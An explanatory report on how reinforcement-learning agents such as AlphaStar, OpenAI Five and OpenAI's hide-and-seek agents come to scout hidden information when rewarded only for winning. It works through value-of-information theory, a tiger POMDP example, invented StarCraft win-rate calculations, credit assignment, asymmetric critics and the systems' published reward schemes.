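# Scouting and information-gathering learned by game-playing agents without a reward for it

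## Hidden information, scouting and what counts as an unrewarded behaviour

In many strategy games each player sees only part of the board. Scouting means giving up time, units or safety to learn something hidden about the opponent or the map. Human players scout because their plans depend on what the opponent is doing. Some agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error from a numerical reward, also scout. They send units to look, place devices that reveal the map, or sacrifice material to find out what an opponent has. The question is whether they learned to scout only because it helped them win.

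StarCraft II, a science-fiction game in which two players build bases and armies in real time, gives a simple example of scouting. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who mine the minerals needed to build everything else. Early on, a player sends one worker away from mining to look at the opponent's base. The worker gathers no minerals while it is away and may die there, but it lets the player see the opponent's buildings. In *Oriol Vinyals*, a 2019 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, the lead researcher of the StarCraft agent AlphaStar compared the choice of strategy to rock-paper-scissors. One player may aim for spaceships, another for invisible units, and a player who knows the opponent's choice can prepare a counter. Vinyals added that scouting can also reveal something the scouting player wanted to hide. Finding no buildings in the opponent's base is also useful, because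 it suggests that the opponent has put them somewhere else, perhaps next to the scouting player's own base.

Scouting is necessary because of the fog of war, the rule that a player sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), who introduced the game as a research environment in *StarCraft II*, noted that the detailed view also covers only a small area, which the player has to move around like a camera. The player must also remember what a scout saw, because the fog returns once the scout leaves or dies. Vinyals gave the example of glimpsing an enemy worker on its way somewhere, which may mean a new enemy base there later.

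A few technical terms recur throughout. The policy is the trained function, here a neural network, that turns what the agent has observed so far into its next action. The reward is a number that the designers attach to events, and training adjusts the policy to collect more of it. A terminal reward comes only with the result of the game, such as +1 for a win and -1 for a loss. A shaped reward adds payments along the way for events the designers think useful, such as gaining gold. The critic is a network that predicts future reward during training and so tells the policy which actions did better than expected. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, write this as an advantage:

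A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the expected reward from that situation overall. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. If sending the worker leads to more wins than the critic predicted, the policy will send it more often.

In self-play, an agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents get harder to beat as it improves. In imitation learning, a network learns from recorded human games to predict what the human did next.

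### Three systems from 2018 and 2019

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II one against one. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that an early version had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to nil each (*AlphaStar*, 2019). *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reported that the final version ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. It first learned by imitating 971,000 human replays, then through league training, a form of self-play with a varied pool of opponents, some of which train specifically to exploit the main agents' weaknesses. The fog hides any enemy unit that AlphaStar's own units cannot see, and some attributes of visible enemy units stay hidden while those units are outside its camera.

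OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a structure in the other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes ten months of self-play that led to a 2-0 win over the world champions, team OG, on 13 April 2019. The system then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Each team sees the map only near its own units and buildings, and all five heroes share that view. When an enemy hero goes out of sight, the network keeps receiving the last observation of it and the time since then.

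The hide-and-seek agents, also from OpenAI, move around a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), one to three hiders played against one to three seekers and developed as many as six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy. These included hiders building shelters from boxes and seekers using ramps to climb into them. An agent sees other agents and objects only if they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks the line of sight.

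AI has moved far beyond all three systems. They are useful here because their designers documented what the agents could observe, what they were rewarded for and how they were trained, so we can ask where a behaviour came from.

The critic is used only during training, so designers may give it information that the policy lacks. AlphaStar's critic received the opponent's observations, and the critic in hide-and-seek received the entire state of the game. In a test against fixed opponents, AlphaStar's average win rate was 82% with this addition and 22% without it. The policy never receives the hidden information itself, so during a game it still has to find things out through its own moves.

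### Five ways an agent can come to scout

Everything that reinforcement learning strengthens has some connection with reward, so "unrewarded" needs a narrower meaning. Here, scouting counts as unrewarded if the agent receives the same reward for the same game result whether or not it scouted. People may still have supplied the behaviour, either through examples or by coding it by hand.

The simplest way to make an agent scout is to give it an information reward, which it earns for seeing, discovering or predicting something, whether or not that helps it win. Baker and colleagues trained such agents as a comparison for their hide-and-seek players. One method counted how often the agent had been in each state and rewarded it for reaching rare ones. The agent's behaviour depended on what the researchers chose to count. When they counted only the positions of boxes, the agent travelled widely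 and pushed the boxes about. When they counted the full range of observations, the agent moved much less and the boxes moved even less. Because such an agent is rewarded for looking around, its behaviour is not evidence of what winning requires. AlphaStar had no such reward, and Vinyals said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that there was no additional reward for predicting the enemy.

A shaped reward can encourage scouting indirectly. OpenAI Five earned reward for gaining gold and damaging enemy towers, among other things, and a hero that walks into the fog to do either uncovers part of the map on the way. Shaped rewards can also discourage scouting. The 2017 environment of Vinyals and colleagues lets researchers train agents on a running score that counts resources, upgrades, and surviving units and buildings. A worker that stops mining to scout the enemy slows the growth of that score, and its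 death lowers the score.

Agents trained to imitate human players copy their scouting. A network that accurately predicts good players' actions will send a worker across the map at about the usual time, even if nothing in its later play depends on what the worker finds. This makes AlphaStar's scouting ambiguous. The version trained by imitation alone already ranked above 84% of human players. Later training penalised the agent whenever its action probabilities moved away from the imitated ones, so an inherited habit could persist without contributing much to its wins.

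Programmers can also hard-code the behaviour as rules. Vinyals's earlier StarCraft bot, made at Berkeley, followed rules such as "if you have more than three units, attack". StarCraft II's built-in opponent also uses handcrafted rules, and its three strongest levels cheat, either with extra resources or with a view through the fog that makes scouting pointless. OpenAI Five was partly scripted. A script bought its items, including observer wards, which reveal the area around them. The policy decided when and where to plant the wards, so only the planting could have been learned.

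In the remaining case, which is the one this report is about, the agent happens to scout during training, wins more often when it does, and so scouts more. A clean example would be an agent trained with only a terminal reward and no human games or scripts. None of the three systems, in its main form, meets all of these conditions. AlphaStar started from human play, OpenAI Five had a shaped reward and scripted purchases, and the seekers in hide-and-seek were rewarded directly for having a hider in view. An agent can also learn by more than one route. It might first learn to scout from human replays and then, under a reward for winning, learn better times to do it.

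### Looking, probing and seeing by accident

A behaviour may not be scouting even when its origin is clear. An agent may come to know more about its opponent in one of three ways.

The agent may have moved a unit or the camera in order to see. A camera move shows more detail about places that the agent's own units already see, but it does not lift the fog. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October announcement of the final version, each camera move used up one of the 22 actions the agent could take in any five seconds. That is a small loss compared with sending a worker to scout, since the worker stops mining and may die. The version that beat TLO and MaNa did not use up actions this way, because it observed all visible units at once without a camera.

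The agent may have been probing, which means provoking a reaction in order to learn from it. For example, a player might attack the edge of a base with a few units to see what comes to defend it. Probing is hard to recognise from outside because the same attack could be meant only to do damage.

An agent may instead have seen something as a by-product of moving for another reason. Berner and colleagues noted that OpenAI Five moved its heroes back and forth across the map much more often than human teams do. This travel must have revealed a lot, but the heroes could equally have been moving to fight or collect gold, so their movement alone does not show whether they were scouting.

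Two changes to the game would separate these cases. The first removes the fog, so the agent gets the information without scouting. The second keeps the fog but stops the opponent from reacting.

| Behaviour | If the agent sees everything anyway | If the opponent cannot react |
|---|---|---|
| Looking: a worker visits the enemy base and leaves | The visits lose their point | The visits still pay |
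| Probing: a small attack to see what defends | The attack loses most of its point | The attack loses its point |
| Incidental seeing: a hero crosses the fog to collect gold | The trip continues | The trip continues |

The agent may need further training before its behaviour changes, because a fixed policy can keep making trips that no longer serve any purpose. The entry for probing under full sight also needs qualifying, because seeing every unit does not reveal how the opponent will use them.

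Where nobody has run such tests, records of ordinary games still offer weaker evidence. One sign of scouting is a risk or sacrifice that no fight or resource explains, such as sending a unit along a dangerous route. Timing is another sign. Vinyals described human players as scouting when they begin to have serious doubts about what is on the other side of the map, so an agent that scouts at the same minute in every game, whatever it already knows, looks more like it is copying. The most informative sign is that the agent uses what it sees, preparing differently after seeing one building than after seeing another. All of these signs are hard to judge from a replay. Berner and colleagues wrote of their own system that "it is often difficult to infer the intentions of an RL agent", and they gave a simpler example than scouting, which was whether a hero was planning to take a tower or just dealing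 whatever damage it could in the next few seconds.

### Exploration in training and scouting in play

The word "exploration" causes some confusion because researchers use it in two senses. When Vinyals and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a player has to explore the map to determine the opponent's state, they meant scouting. In reinforcement learning, the word more often means trying actions whose results are still unknown so that training can find a better policy. Exploration in this second sense may well lose the agent the current game, whereas scouting is meant to help win it.

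In OpenAI Five's training, exploration had little to do with hidden enemies. Its designers used an entropy bonus, a training term that favours spreading probability over many actions, and reduced its weight from 0.01 to 0.001 as training went on. They also gave Roshan, a powerful monster at a known place on the map, a random amount of health in each training game. Early agents could then sometimes kill it, whereas they would otherwise have learned never to go near it. Neither method gives a hero any information about where its opponents are. An information reward is harder to classify, because researchers usually add one to improve exploration, but an agent trained on it may keep seeking novelty in play.

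Exploration in the learner's sense serves no purpose once training stops, but scouting can continue because the actions of a policy with fixed parameters still depend on everything it has observed since the start of the game. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both used networks with an internal memory to retain these observations, so a building seen early could affect a decision made minutes later.

An agent has to stumble on scouting during training before a reward for winning can strengthen it. Vinyals considered exploration the core difficulty for AlphaStar. An untrained agent acts at random, and almost any action in the opening minutes of StarCraft is bad because it takes workers off the minerals. A first scouting trip is also likely to look bad because the agent has not yet learned to use what it sees, so it loses mining time and gains nothing. Berner and colleagues met a general form of this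 problem when they gave their agent control of new actions. Sometimes it quickly learned never to use one, and so never found the few situations in which the action would have helped.

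## Why a reward for winning alone can make information worth its cost

An agent rewarded only for winning gets no reward for looking at the enemy base, but looking can still increase its wins overall. Small examples are enough to calculate when this happens, and they also show why an agent may fail to learn to scout.

### What a look is worth

The value of information is how much the expected result improves when someone can learn something before choosing, not counting the cost of learning it. Sheridan (1995), in *Reflections on information and information value*, traces the idea to Ronald Howard, who in 1966 compared what people can gain by acting with and without knowledge of an event. Sheridan contrasts this with Claude Shannon's older measure of information, which is how much a message reduces uncertainty. A fact can remove a great deal of uncertainty and still be worth nothing in Howard's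 sense if the person would have done the same thing anyway. An information reward is usually based on something closer to Shannon's quantity, while a reward for winning encourages gathering information only for its value in Howard's sense.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information can never lower the expected result of someone who decides alone. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Call the possible situations H₁, H₂ and so on, the possible findings of a look E₁, E₂ and so on, and the worth of act j in situation i u(i, j). The expected results are then:

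Without looking: max over j of Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) u(i, j)

With looking: Σₖ P(Eₖ) × [max over j of Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) u(i, j)]

A player who looks before acting can choose a different act for each finding, instead of one act for every situation. The player can still choose the same act every time, so looking cannot make the average result worse. It improves the average unless a single act is best whatever the look reveals.

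Good's proof concerns a person with degrees of belief, which a network trained on wins and losses may not have. Torsell describes an earlier argument, published by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931, that is closer to how a game-playing agent is trained. Hosiasson considered a long series of bets on the same kind of event. If the probabilities behind the bets match how often the events happen, a bettor with more information will actually gain at least as much over the series as one with less. Training also depends on frequencies, since it strengthens whatever has won more often.

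The proof depends on conditions that games often break. The first, according to Skyrms in *The Value of Knowledge*, is that observing something must not change it. In his example from an Abbott and Costello film, Costello lights a match to check that it is dry, which uses it up. The second is that the person must respond well to the evidence, which rules out a compulsive loser who understands it perfectly and then picks the worst option. A scout can break the first condition because an opponent who sees it may change plans. An agent early in training breaks the second because it has not yet learned to respond well to what it sees. Even when both conditions hold, a scouting trip is worthwhile only if the information is worth more than what the agent gives up to get it.

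### The tiger problem

The standard model of a decision with hidden facts is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a leads from state s to state s′, a reward for each action in each state, a set of observations, and the probability O(s′, a, o) of observing o after action a has led to s′. The agent never sees the state itself. It can keep a belief state b, which gives a probability to every possible state, and update it after each action and observation:

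b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information. Any action may do both, and the agent judges every action by the reward it leads to, so scouting needs no reward of its own.

In a well-known example, an agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the safe door earns a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. The agent may also listen, which brings a penalty of 1 each time and indicates the correct door with probability 85%. In the original problem, the tiger is placed behind a random door after each opening and the game continues. The arithmetic is simpler if the game ends after the agent opens one door.

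An agent that opens a door at once expects ½ × 10 − ½ × 100 = −45. If it listens once and trusts what it hears, it expects 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 − 1 = −7.5. It does better still if it keeps listening until it has heard the tiger more often on one side than on the other by a fixed margin:

| Rule | Chance of opening the safe door | Average number of listens | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open at once | 50% | 0 | −45 |
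| Listen once, then open | 85% | 1 | −7.5 |
| Listen exactly twice, then open | 85% | 2 | −8.5 |
| Listen until one side is two ahead | 97.0% | 2.7 | +4.0 |
| Listen until one side is three ahead | 99.5% | 4.2 | +5.2 |
| Listen until one side is four ahead | 99.9% | 5.7 | +4.2 |

Listening earns nothing and lowers the agent's total each time, yet the agent does best by listening at least three times. It should stop once further listening would lower its expected total by more than the remaining risk of the tiger does.

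Listening exactly twice is worse than listening once. If the two sounds agree, the agent opens the door it would have opened anyway. If they disagree, both doors are equally likely to be the right one. The second listen therefore never improves the decision by itself. It is worthwhile only if the agent will keep listening when the sounds conflict, so the value of gathering information depends on what the agent does afterwards.

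In the repeating version, where later rewards count for less, Kaelbling and colleagues calculated that the agent should stop listening once it has heard one side two more times than the other. More listening also delays the next pair of doors. When they lowered the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the required lead rose from two to five. Less accurate listening can therefore justify more of it, but only up to a point, since listening with 50% accuracy would be worthless.

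### An invented StarCraft case

The same reasoning applies to choosing a build, the order in which a StarCraft player makes buildings and units. In an example with invented numbers, some opponents rush, attacking with a few cheap units in the opening minutes, and the rest play a standard build. The agent can choose a standard build, which wins 55% of games against a standard opponent and 20% against a rush, or a defensive build, which wins 40% against a standard opponent and 70% against a rush. Sending a worker to scout reveals the opponent's choice in time for the agent to respond, but lowers the agent's chance of winning by 2 percentage points.

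Suppose that 20% of opponents rush. An agent that always plays the standard build wins 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 20 = 48% of its games, and one that always defends wins 46%. An agent that scouts and then chooses the right build wins 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 70 − 2 = 56%. Compared with always playing the standard build, the information adds 10 points to the win rate and the act of scouting subtracts 2, for a net gain of 8. With a terminal reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, scouting raises the average reward from −0.04 to +0.12, even though the reward depends only on the result of the game.

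The gain depends on how mixed the opponents are:

| Share of opponents who rush | Standard build, no scout | Defensive build, no scout | Scout, then choose | Gain over the better blind choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 40% | 53% | −2 |
| 4% | 53.6% | 41.2% | 53.6% | 0 |
| 20% | 48% | 46% | 56% | +8 |
| 50% | 37.5% | 55% | 60.5% | +5.5 |
| 87% | 24.6% | 66.1% | 66.1% | about 0 |
| 100% | 20% | 70% | 68% | −2 |

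Scouting improves the chance of winning only when opponents rush between 4% and about 87% of the time. The gain is largest at 23%, where a player who doesn't scout would do equally well with either build. Outside that range, one build is right so often that scouting isn't worth the use of a worker. An agent that trains against opponents who all play the same way therefore has no reason to scout, however much of the map is hidden. A varied pool of opponents, such as AlphaStar's league, can give it one.

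### Looking and reacting must be learned together

The table assumes an agent that always makes good use of what it sees. Early in training it will not. Suppose that the agent scouts in a share s of its games and that 20% of opponents rush. When its scout sees a rush, it switches to the defensive build with probability q, and in all other cases it plays the standard build. Its win rate in percent is then:

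W = 48 + s × (10q − 2)

If q is below one fifth, the bracket is negative and scouting lowers the win rate. An agent that responds to one rush in ten wins 47% of games if it always scouts and 48% if it never does. Trained on wins, such an agent will learn to stop scouting, even though it would win 56% if it scouted and responded well.

A better response, in turn, adds little to the win rate if the agent rarely scouts. Raising q from 10% to 20% adds one point to the win rate of an agent that scouts in every game, but only a twentieth of a point if it scouts in one game out of twenty. As scouting becomes rarer, the agent has fewer chances to learn how to respond, and it may give up scouting before q reaches 20%. An agent that starts from human games can copy both the scouting and the response, so it may begin with q already high enough for scouting to be worthwhile.

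Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, and demonstrate it with trained agents. Their agents had one episode to look around a new environment and a second to earn reward there. The paper calls the looking "exploration", but it is closer to scouting. In one test, a simulated agent had to walk around a barrier and read a sign that named a colour. It then earned +1 for collecting the object of that colour, −1 for the wrong object and 0 for collecting nothing. The agents that learned both skills together, from the final reward alone, never learned to read the sign. They stayed away from all the objects and earned close to nothing.

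DREAM, the method Liu and colleagues proposed, did learn to read it. During training, DREAM is told which task it faces, and by learning to do the task it identifies what information the task requires. It then uses a separate information reward for exploration, based on how much of that information each step reveals. DREAM's success therefore shows how useful it can be to reward information-gathering directly, but not whether a reward for winning would have been enough.

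Liu and colleagues note that a large enough network can still, in principle, find the best behaviour from the final reward alone, but that local optima and the amount of experience needed make this difficult. They proved that, in a simple case, the extra experience needed grows exponentially with the length of the episode. In a cooking task, one of the ordinary agents sometimes checked the fridges before it had to fetch ingredients, but it earned only slightly more than an agent that never looked. Large game-playing systems train on vastly more games, which helps them get past these obstacles but does not remove them.

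### How a win reaches a move made minutes earlier

Even an agent that responds well has to connect a win with a worker it sent out long before. This is the credit assignment problem, which Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe as learning how much an action influenced an outcome from a limited amount of experience. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly in the direction that raises expected reward, solve it by averaging over many games. In a game with fog, the policy π acts on the history h, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far. The direction of the adjustment is:

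∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) × A(hₜ, aₜ) ]

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the change to the network that would make the chosen action more likely in that situation. The advantage A sets the size and direction of the change. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Take the invented case again, with 20% rushes and an agent that always responds correctly but scouts in only 5% of its games. Its average reward is 0.05 × 0.12 + 0.95 × (−0.04) = −0.032. Without discounting, and with a simple critic that predicts this average throughout the game, training proceeds as follows:

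1. In the first minute the policy happens to choose the 5% option and sends a worker. No reward follows.
2. The worker sees a rush. The agent builds defences, survives and wins ten minutes later, and receives +1.
3. The result is 1.032 better than the critic predicted, so training raises the probability of sending a worker in the situation where the agent sent it. It raises the probability of building defences after seeing a rush by the same rule.
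4. Training also raises the probability of every other action in that game, including the pointless ones.
5. Other games end in defeat, and there training lowers the probability of every action by the same rule, with a factor of −0.968.

Over many games, the adjustments to a pointless action cancel out because the action occurs as often in wins as in losses. The agent wins 56% of the games in which it scouts and 48% of the others, so the adjustments to scouting do not cancel out. The average advantage of scouting is 0.56 × 1.032 − 0.44 × 0.968, or about +0.15.

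This signal is weak compared with the noise. At AlphaStar's limit of 22 actions in five seconds, a ten-minute game can contain 2,640 actions, all of which share the credit for one result. *SpikeCredit* (2026) notes that many step-by-step explanations are compatible with the same final outcome. The agent also loses 44% of the games in which it scouts correctly, and each loss makes scouting a little less likely. An 8-point difference in win rate takes about 150 scouting games to distinguish from chance, by the usual standard of two standard errors. An agent that scouts in 5% of its games needs to play about 3,000 games to reach that number. That is few for a large system, but the estimate holds everything else fixed, while in real training the agent's other habits and its opponents keep changing.

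A better critic gives credit much sooner. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, describe the common shortcut of replacing the advantage with the change in the critic's prediction from one step to the next:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ)

With a terminal reward, rₜ is zero until the end of the game. In the example, an accurate critic predicts a 48.4% chance of winning before the agent decides whether to scout. When the worker sets out, the prediction rises to 56%, and training can strengthen the decision at once. If the worker then finds a rush, the prediction rises to 68%, and if it finds a standard build, the prediction drops to 53%. These later changes depend on which opponent the agent happened to meet, and they average out to zero. But the critic has to learn all these predictions from finished games, so it shortens the delay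 only after many games.

Discounting can remove the incentive to gather information when the win comes much later. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.00004 of its full value; with γ at 0.999, it counts for 0.37. In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to catch another. They set γ to 0.999 when they added a wall that could hide the target, so that rewards could reinforce earlier actions.

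Louette and colleagues note that the same training also teaches the policy's memory to keep what the policy needs to act. The reward doesn't depend on whether the memory reconstructs the hidden state. The agent will remember a glimpse of an enemy building if remembering such glimpses has helped it win.

### Critics that see through the fog

Designers let the critics of AlphaStar and the hide-and-seek agents see hidden parts of the game. Baisero and Amato showed that this can fail when the critic receives the true state of the game but none of the agent's observations. The agent's next moves depend on what it has observed. Two games can be in the same state even though the agent has seen the enemy's plan in only one of them, and a state-only critic has to give both the same value.

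In the StarCraft case, suppose the opponent is rushing and the agent scouts in 5% of games. A state-only critic learns to predict the average win rate of informed agents (68%) and uninformed agents (20%), weighted by how often each occurs, which is 0.05 × 68 + 0.95 × 20 = 22.4%. When the scout sees the rush, the game state has not changed, so the prediction stays at 22.4%. It jumps only when the agent begins to build defences. If training relies on step-by-step changes in the prediction, it credits the defences and counts the lost minerals against the scouting trip. A critic that also received the agent's history would raise its prediction as soon as the worker set out. The example exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a real game state includes the worker's position, and many training methods add up rewards over several steps before they rely on the critic.

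Baisero and Amato tested the point on eight navigation tasks that required agents to gather or remember information, with 20 training runs for each method. In one task, Heaven-Hell, the agent comes to a fork with heaven on one side and hell on the other, and can find out which is which by first visiting a priest. The state-only critic gave the fork the same value whether or not the agent had made the visit. Agents trained with it failed, and so did agents whose critic received only the history. Only agents whose critic received both the state and the history learned the task. That critic gave the fork a higher value after a visit to the priest, so training favored the detour.

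Such a critic may look like a hidden payment for information, but Baisero and Amato proved that it is not one. If one averages its predictions over all the states that are possible given the agent's history, the result is exactly the value of that history:

V(h) = E over s given h of V(h, s)

The extra information can therefore make learning faster or more reliable without changing the expected direction of training. A policy trained this way is still rewarded only for winning. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) extended the result from the complete state to any hidden signal that depends on the state. AlphaStar's critic, which received the opponent's observations, is closer to this general case.

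How much harm a state-only critic does varies with the task. In the experiments of Baisero and Amato, it kept up with the best method in only one of the eight tasks. Louette and colleagues found a much smaller difference in their drone chase, where a critic given both the true state and the policy's own memory did only slightly better than a state-only critic, even with the wall in place. But the drone was also rewarded for keeping its target in view, so it never had to learn to look without a reward for looking. They proved that the critic with memory also leaves the direction of training unbiased, but the proof assumes an opponent that follows fixed rules. It does not directly apply to self-play, where the opponent normally learns and has a memory of its own.

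### When the opponent notices

Good's theorem is about someone who decides alone. When other players are involved, even free information can be harmful. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of games in which moving first is an advantage and the second player is worse off for seeing the first player's move. If two drivers are heading straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and one visibly locks the steering wheel, the other has to swerve. The second driver would have been better off unable to see, as long as the first driver knew it, because locking the wheel would then have been pointless. The information is harmful because the other side knows that the player has it. *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) reports that Abraham Neyman pointed this out in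 1991.

The drivers can both lose, whereas in one-on-one StarCraft one player's win is the other's loss. Lehrer and Rosenberg note that in such zero-sum games, additional information can never lower a player's equilibrium result, the result when both sides play as well as possible against each other. An informed player can always ignore the information and use the old strategy, which guarantees the old result against any reply. Lehrer and Rosenberg studied games in which one side learns something hidden. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* reaches the same conclusion for games that hide something from both players, as StarCraft does.

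The guarantee does not account for what a player gives up to get the information, and it does not protect a player who trusts the information too much. Suppose that in the invented case some standard opponents notice the scout and put up a building that suggests a rush. If a share f of them do so without weakening their own position, an agent that always believes its scout wins 56 − 12f percent of its games. If more than two thirds of them bluff, it would win more often by not scouting. If all of them bluff, it wins 44%. An agent that stays at home wins 48%, and one that scouts but ignores what it sees wins 46%, so scouting loses 2 points and believing the false report loses another 2.

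Scouting can also become more valuable when the opponent notices it. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *The value of information in a sealed-bid auction*, found that a better-informed bidder profits more from collecting extra information openly than secretly. In StarCraft, a visible scout can deter a rush. If every rusher who spots the worker switches to a standard build, the scouting agent wins 53% of its games, still 5 percentage points more than without scouting. It gains this without using anything its scout saw, so a rise in wins from scouting does not by itself prove that the agent acts on the information.

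In self-play the opponents also learn, so the share of rushes does not stay at 20%. Suppose that only the agent can scout, that both sides play as well as possible, and that nobody bluffs or reacts to the worker. If scouting were impossible, opponents would rush in 23% of games and the agent would win 46.9%. With scouting, they rush in only 4% of games and the agent wins 53.6%. The agent still scouts in 70% of its games, because rushing would become profitable again if it scouted less. Real self-play may circle this balance without settling on it. Near the balance, 96% of scouting trips find an ordinary opponent, so an observer could easily mistake them for a useless habit.

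## What AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and the hide-and-seek agents were rewarded for

A reward for winning can be enough to make scouting worthwhile, but an agent's scouting may instead come from a reward for information, a shaped reward, human examples or hand-written rules. The published descriptions of all three systems cover their rewards and training methods in enough detail to check for these other sources.

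### AlphaStar's rewards

The final version of AlphaStar received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Vinyals and colleagues did not discount this reward, so a win after half an hour counted as much as a win after five minutes.

The main agents also earned what the paper calls pseudo-rewards, for playing like a particular human. In some training games, the agent received a summary of one human game as an extra input. One part was the build order, the first 20 units and buildings the human made. The other part listed the units, buildings, upgrades and special effects present at any time in the game. The first pseudo-reward depended on the edit distance between the human's build order and the agent's, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. If the human made a pylon and two gateways and the agent made a pylon and one gateway, the distance is 1. The second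 depended on the Hamming distance between the human's list and the agent's, which is the number of entries on which they disagree. Each pseudo-reward was active 25% of the time, so the agent had neither at least half of the time.

Neither part of the summary records where a unit went or what it saw, so the agent earned the same pseudo-reward whether a worker toured the enemy base or mined all game. The summary is linked to scouting only indirectly, through units used mainly to scout. For example, if the human had built an Observer, an invisible, unarmed flying unit of the Protoss race, the agent matched the summary more closely by building one too. It earned no extra pseudo-reward for flying the Observer over the enemy base, but it would have had a scout available more often than it might have if rewarded only for winning.

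In the ranked games against human players, the agents had no summary to follow and chose their own strategies, so any scouting they did was not an attempt to match a particular human game.

The critic that received the opponent's observations made training far more effective but added nothing to the reward. It also received the agent's own observations, so it could value a position more highly if the agent had already scouted it.

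### What AlphaStar took from human players

AlphaStar is much more likely to have learned to scout by imitating human players than from the pseudo-rewards. Vinyals and colleagues first trained the network on the 971,000 replays, which came from the top 22% of players, and then on about 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. The final AlphaStar's ratings were close to that, at 5,835 to 6,275.

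During reinforcement learning, the penalty for departing from the imitated action probabilities kept the agent close to this starting point. Vinyals and colleagues measured the difference as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the imitating network usually sent a worker to scout in the first minute, training would remove the habit only if the extra wins from dropping it outweighed the penalty.

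The league also kept reintroducing human-like play, because the agents trained to exploit weaknesses were periodically reset to the network that imitated humans. The main agents were never reset, but they kept facing opponents that had recently played like humans, which gave them an incentive to watch for human strategies.

Smaller runs show how much AlphaStar depended on human data. All used one map and only Protoss-against-Protoss games, and the ratings are on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0.

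| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from the imitating network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with the summaries of human games as well | 1,540 |

Only the run without human data could have shown whether AlphaStar would learn to scout when rewarded just for winning. But that agent rated below StarCraft II's easiest built-in bot, which scored 418 on the same scale, so if it did not scout, that would tell us little about what a competent agent would do. The other runs show that staying close to human play helped the agent win. Scouting inherited from humans may have contributed, but its effect cannot be separated in the ratings from that of everything else the agent inherited.

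The agents that beat TLO and MaNa have to be judged separately because they came from an earlier league with less uniform rewards. DeepMind wrote in January 2019 that each agent in that league had its own learning objective, which could change during training. One agent might have to beat a specific competitor, and another might have to beat many competitors while building more of a particular unit. None of DeepMind's examples involves scouting, but other objectives might have. These agents also started from human replays. Recordings of the ten games are weaker evidence of unrewarded scouting than recordings of the final version, since viewers cannot tell exactly what each agent was rewarded for.

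### OpenAI Five's shaped reward

OpenAI Five did not learn from human games by imitation. At the start of the project, its designers used their own knowledge of Dota 2 to list events that are usually good or bad for a player, and gave each a value. Berner and colleagues published the full list:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 | Team |
| Change in the health of an Ancient, the building that decides the game | 5 for full health | Team |
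| Destroying a tower | +2.25 to +4.5, depending on the tower | Team |
| Destroying a shrine | +2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | +6 | Team |
| Unlocking stronger creeps, the soldiers that the computer controls | +4 | Team |
| Taking the Aegis, which brings its holder back to life once | +5 | Team |
| Gaining gold | +0.006 per unit | Hero |
| Spending gold on items without using the courier, which carries items from the shop | +0.0006 per unit | Hero |
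| Gaining experience | +0.002 per unit | Hero |
| Change in the hero's health | 2 for full health | Hero |
| Change in mana, the energy for spells | 0.75 for full mana | Hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero |
| Landing the killing blow on a creep | −0.16 | Hero |
| Killing a friendly unit to deny the enemy its reward | +0.15 | Hero |
| Dying | −1 | Hero |
| Losing the courier | −2 | Team |
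| Being outside the assigned lane | −0.15 per second | Hero |

Kills have negative values because they also bring a lot of gold and experience, and the designers wanted to reduce the total reward.

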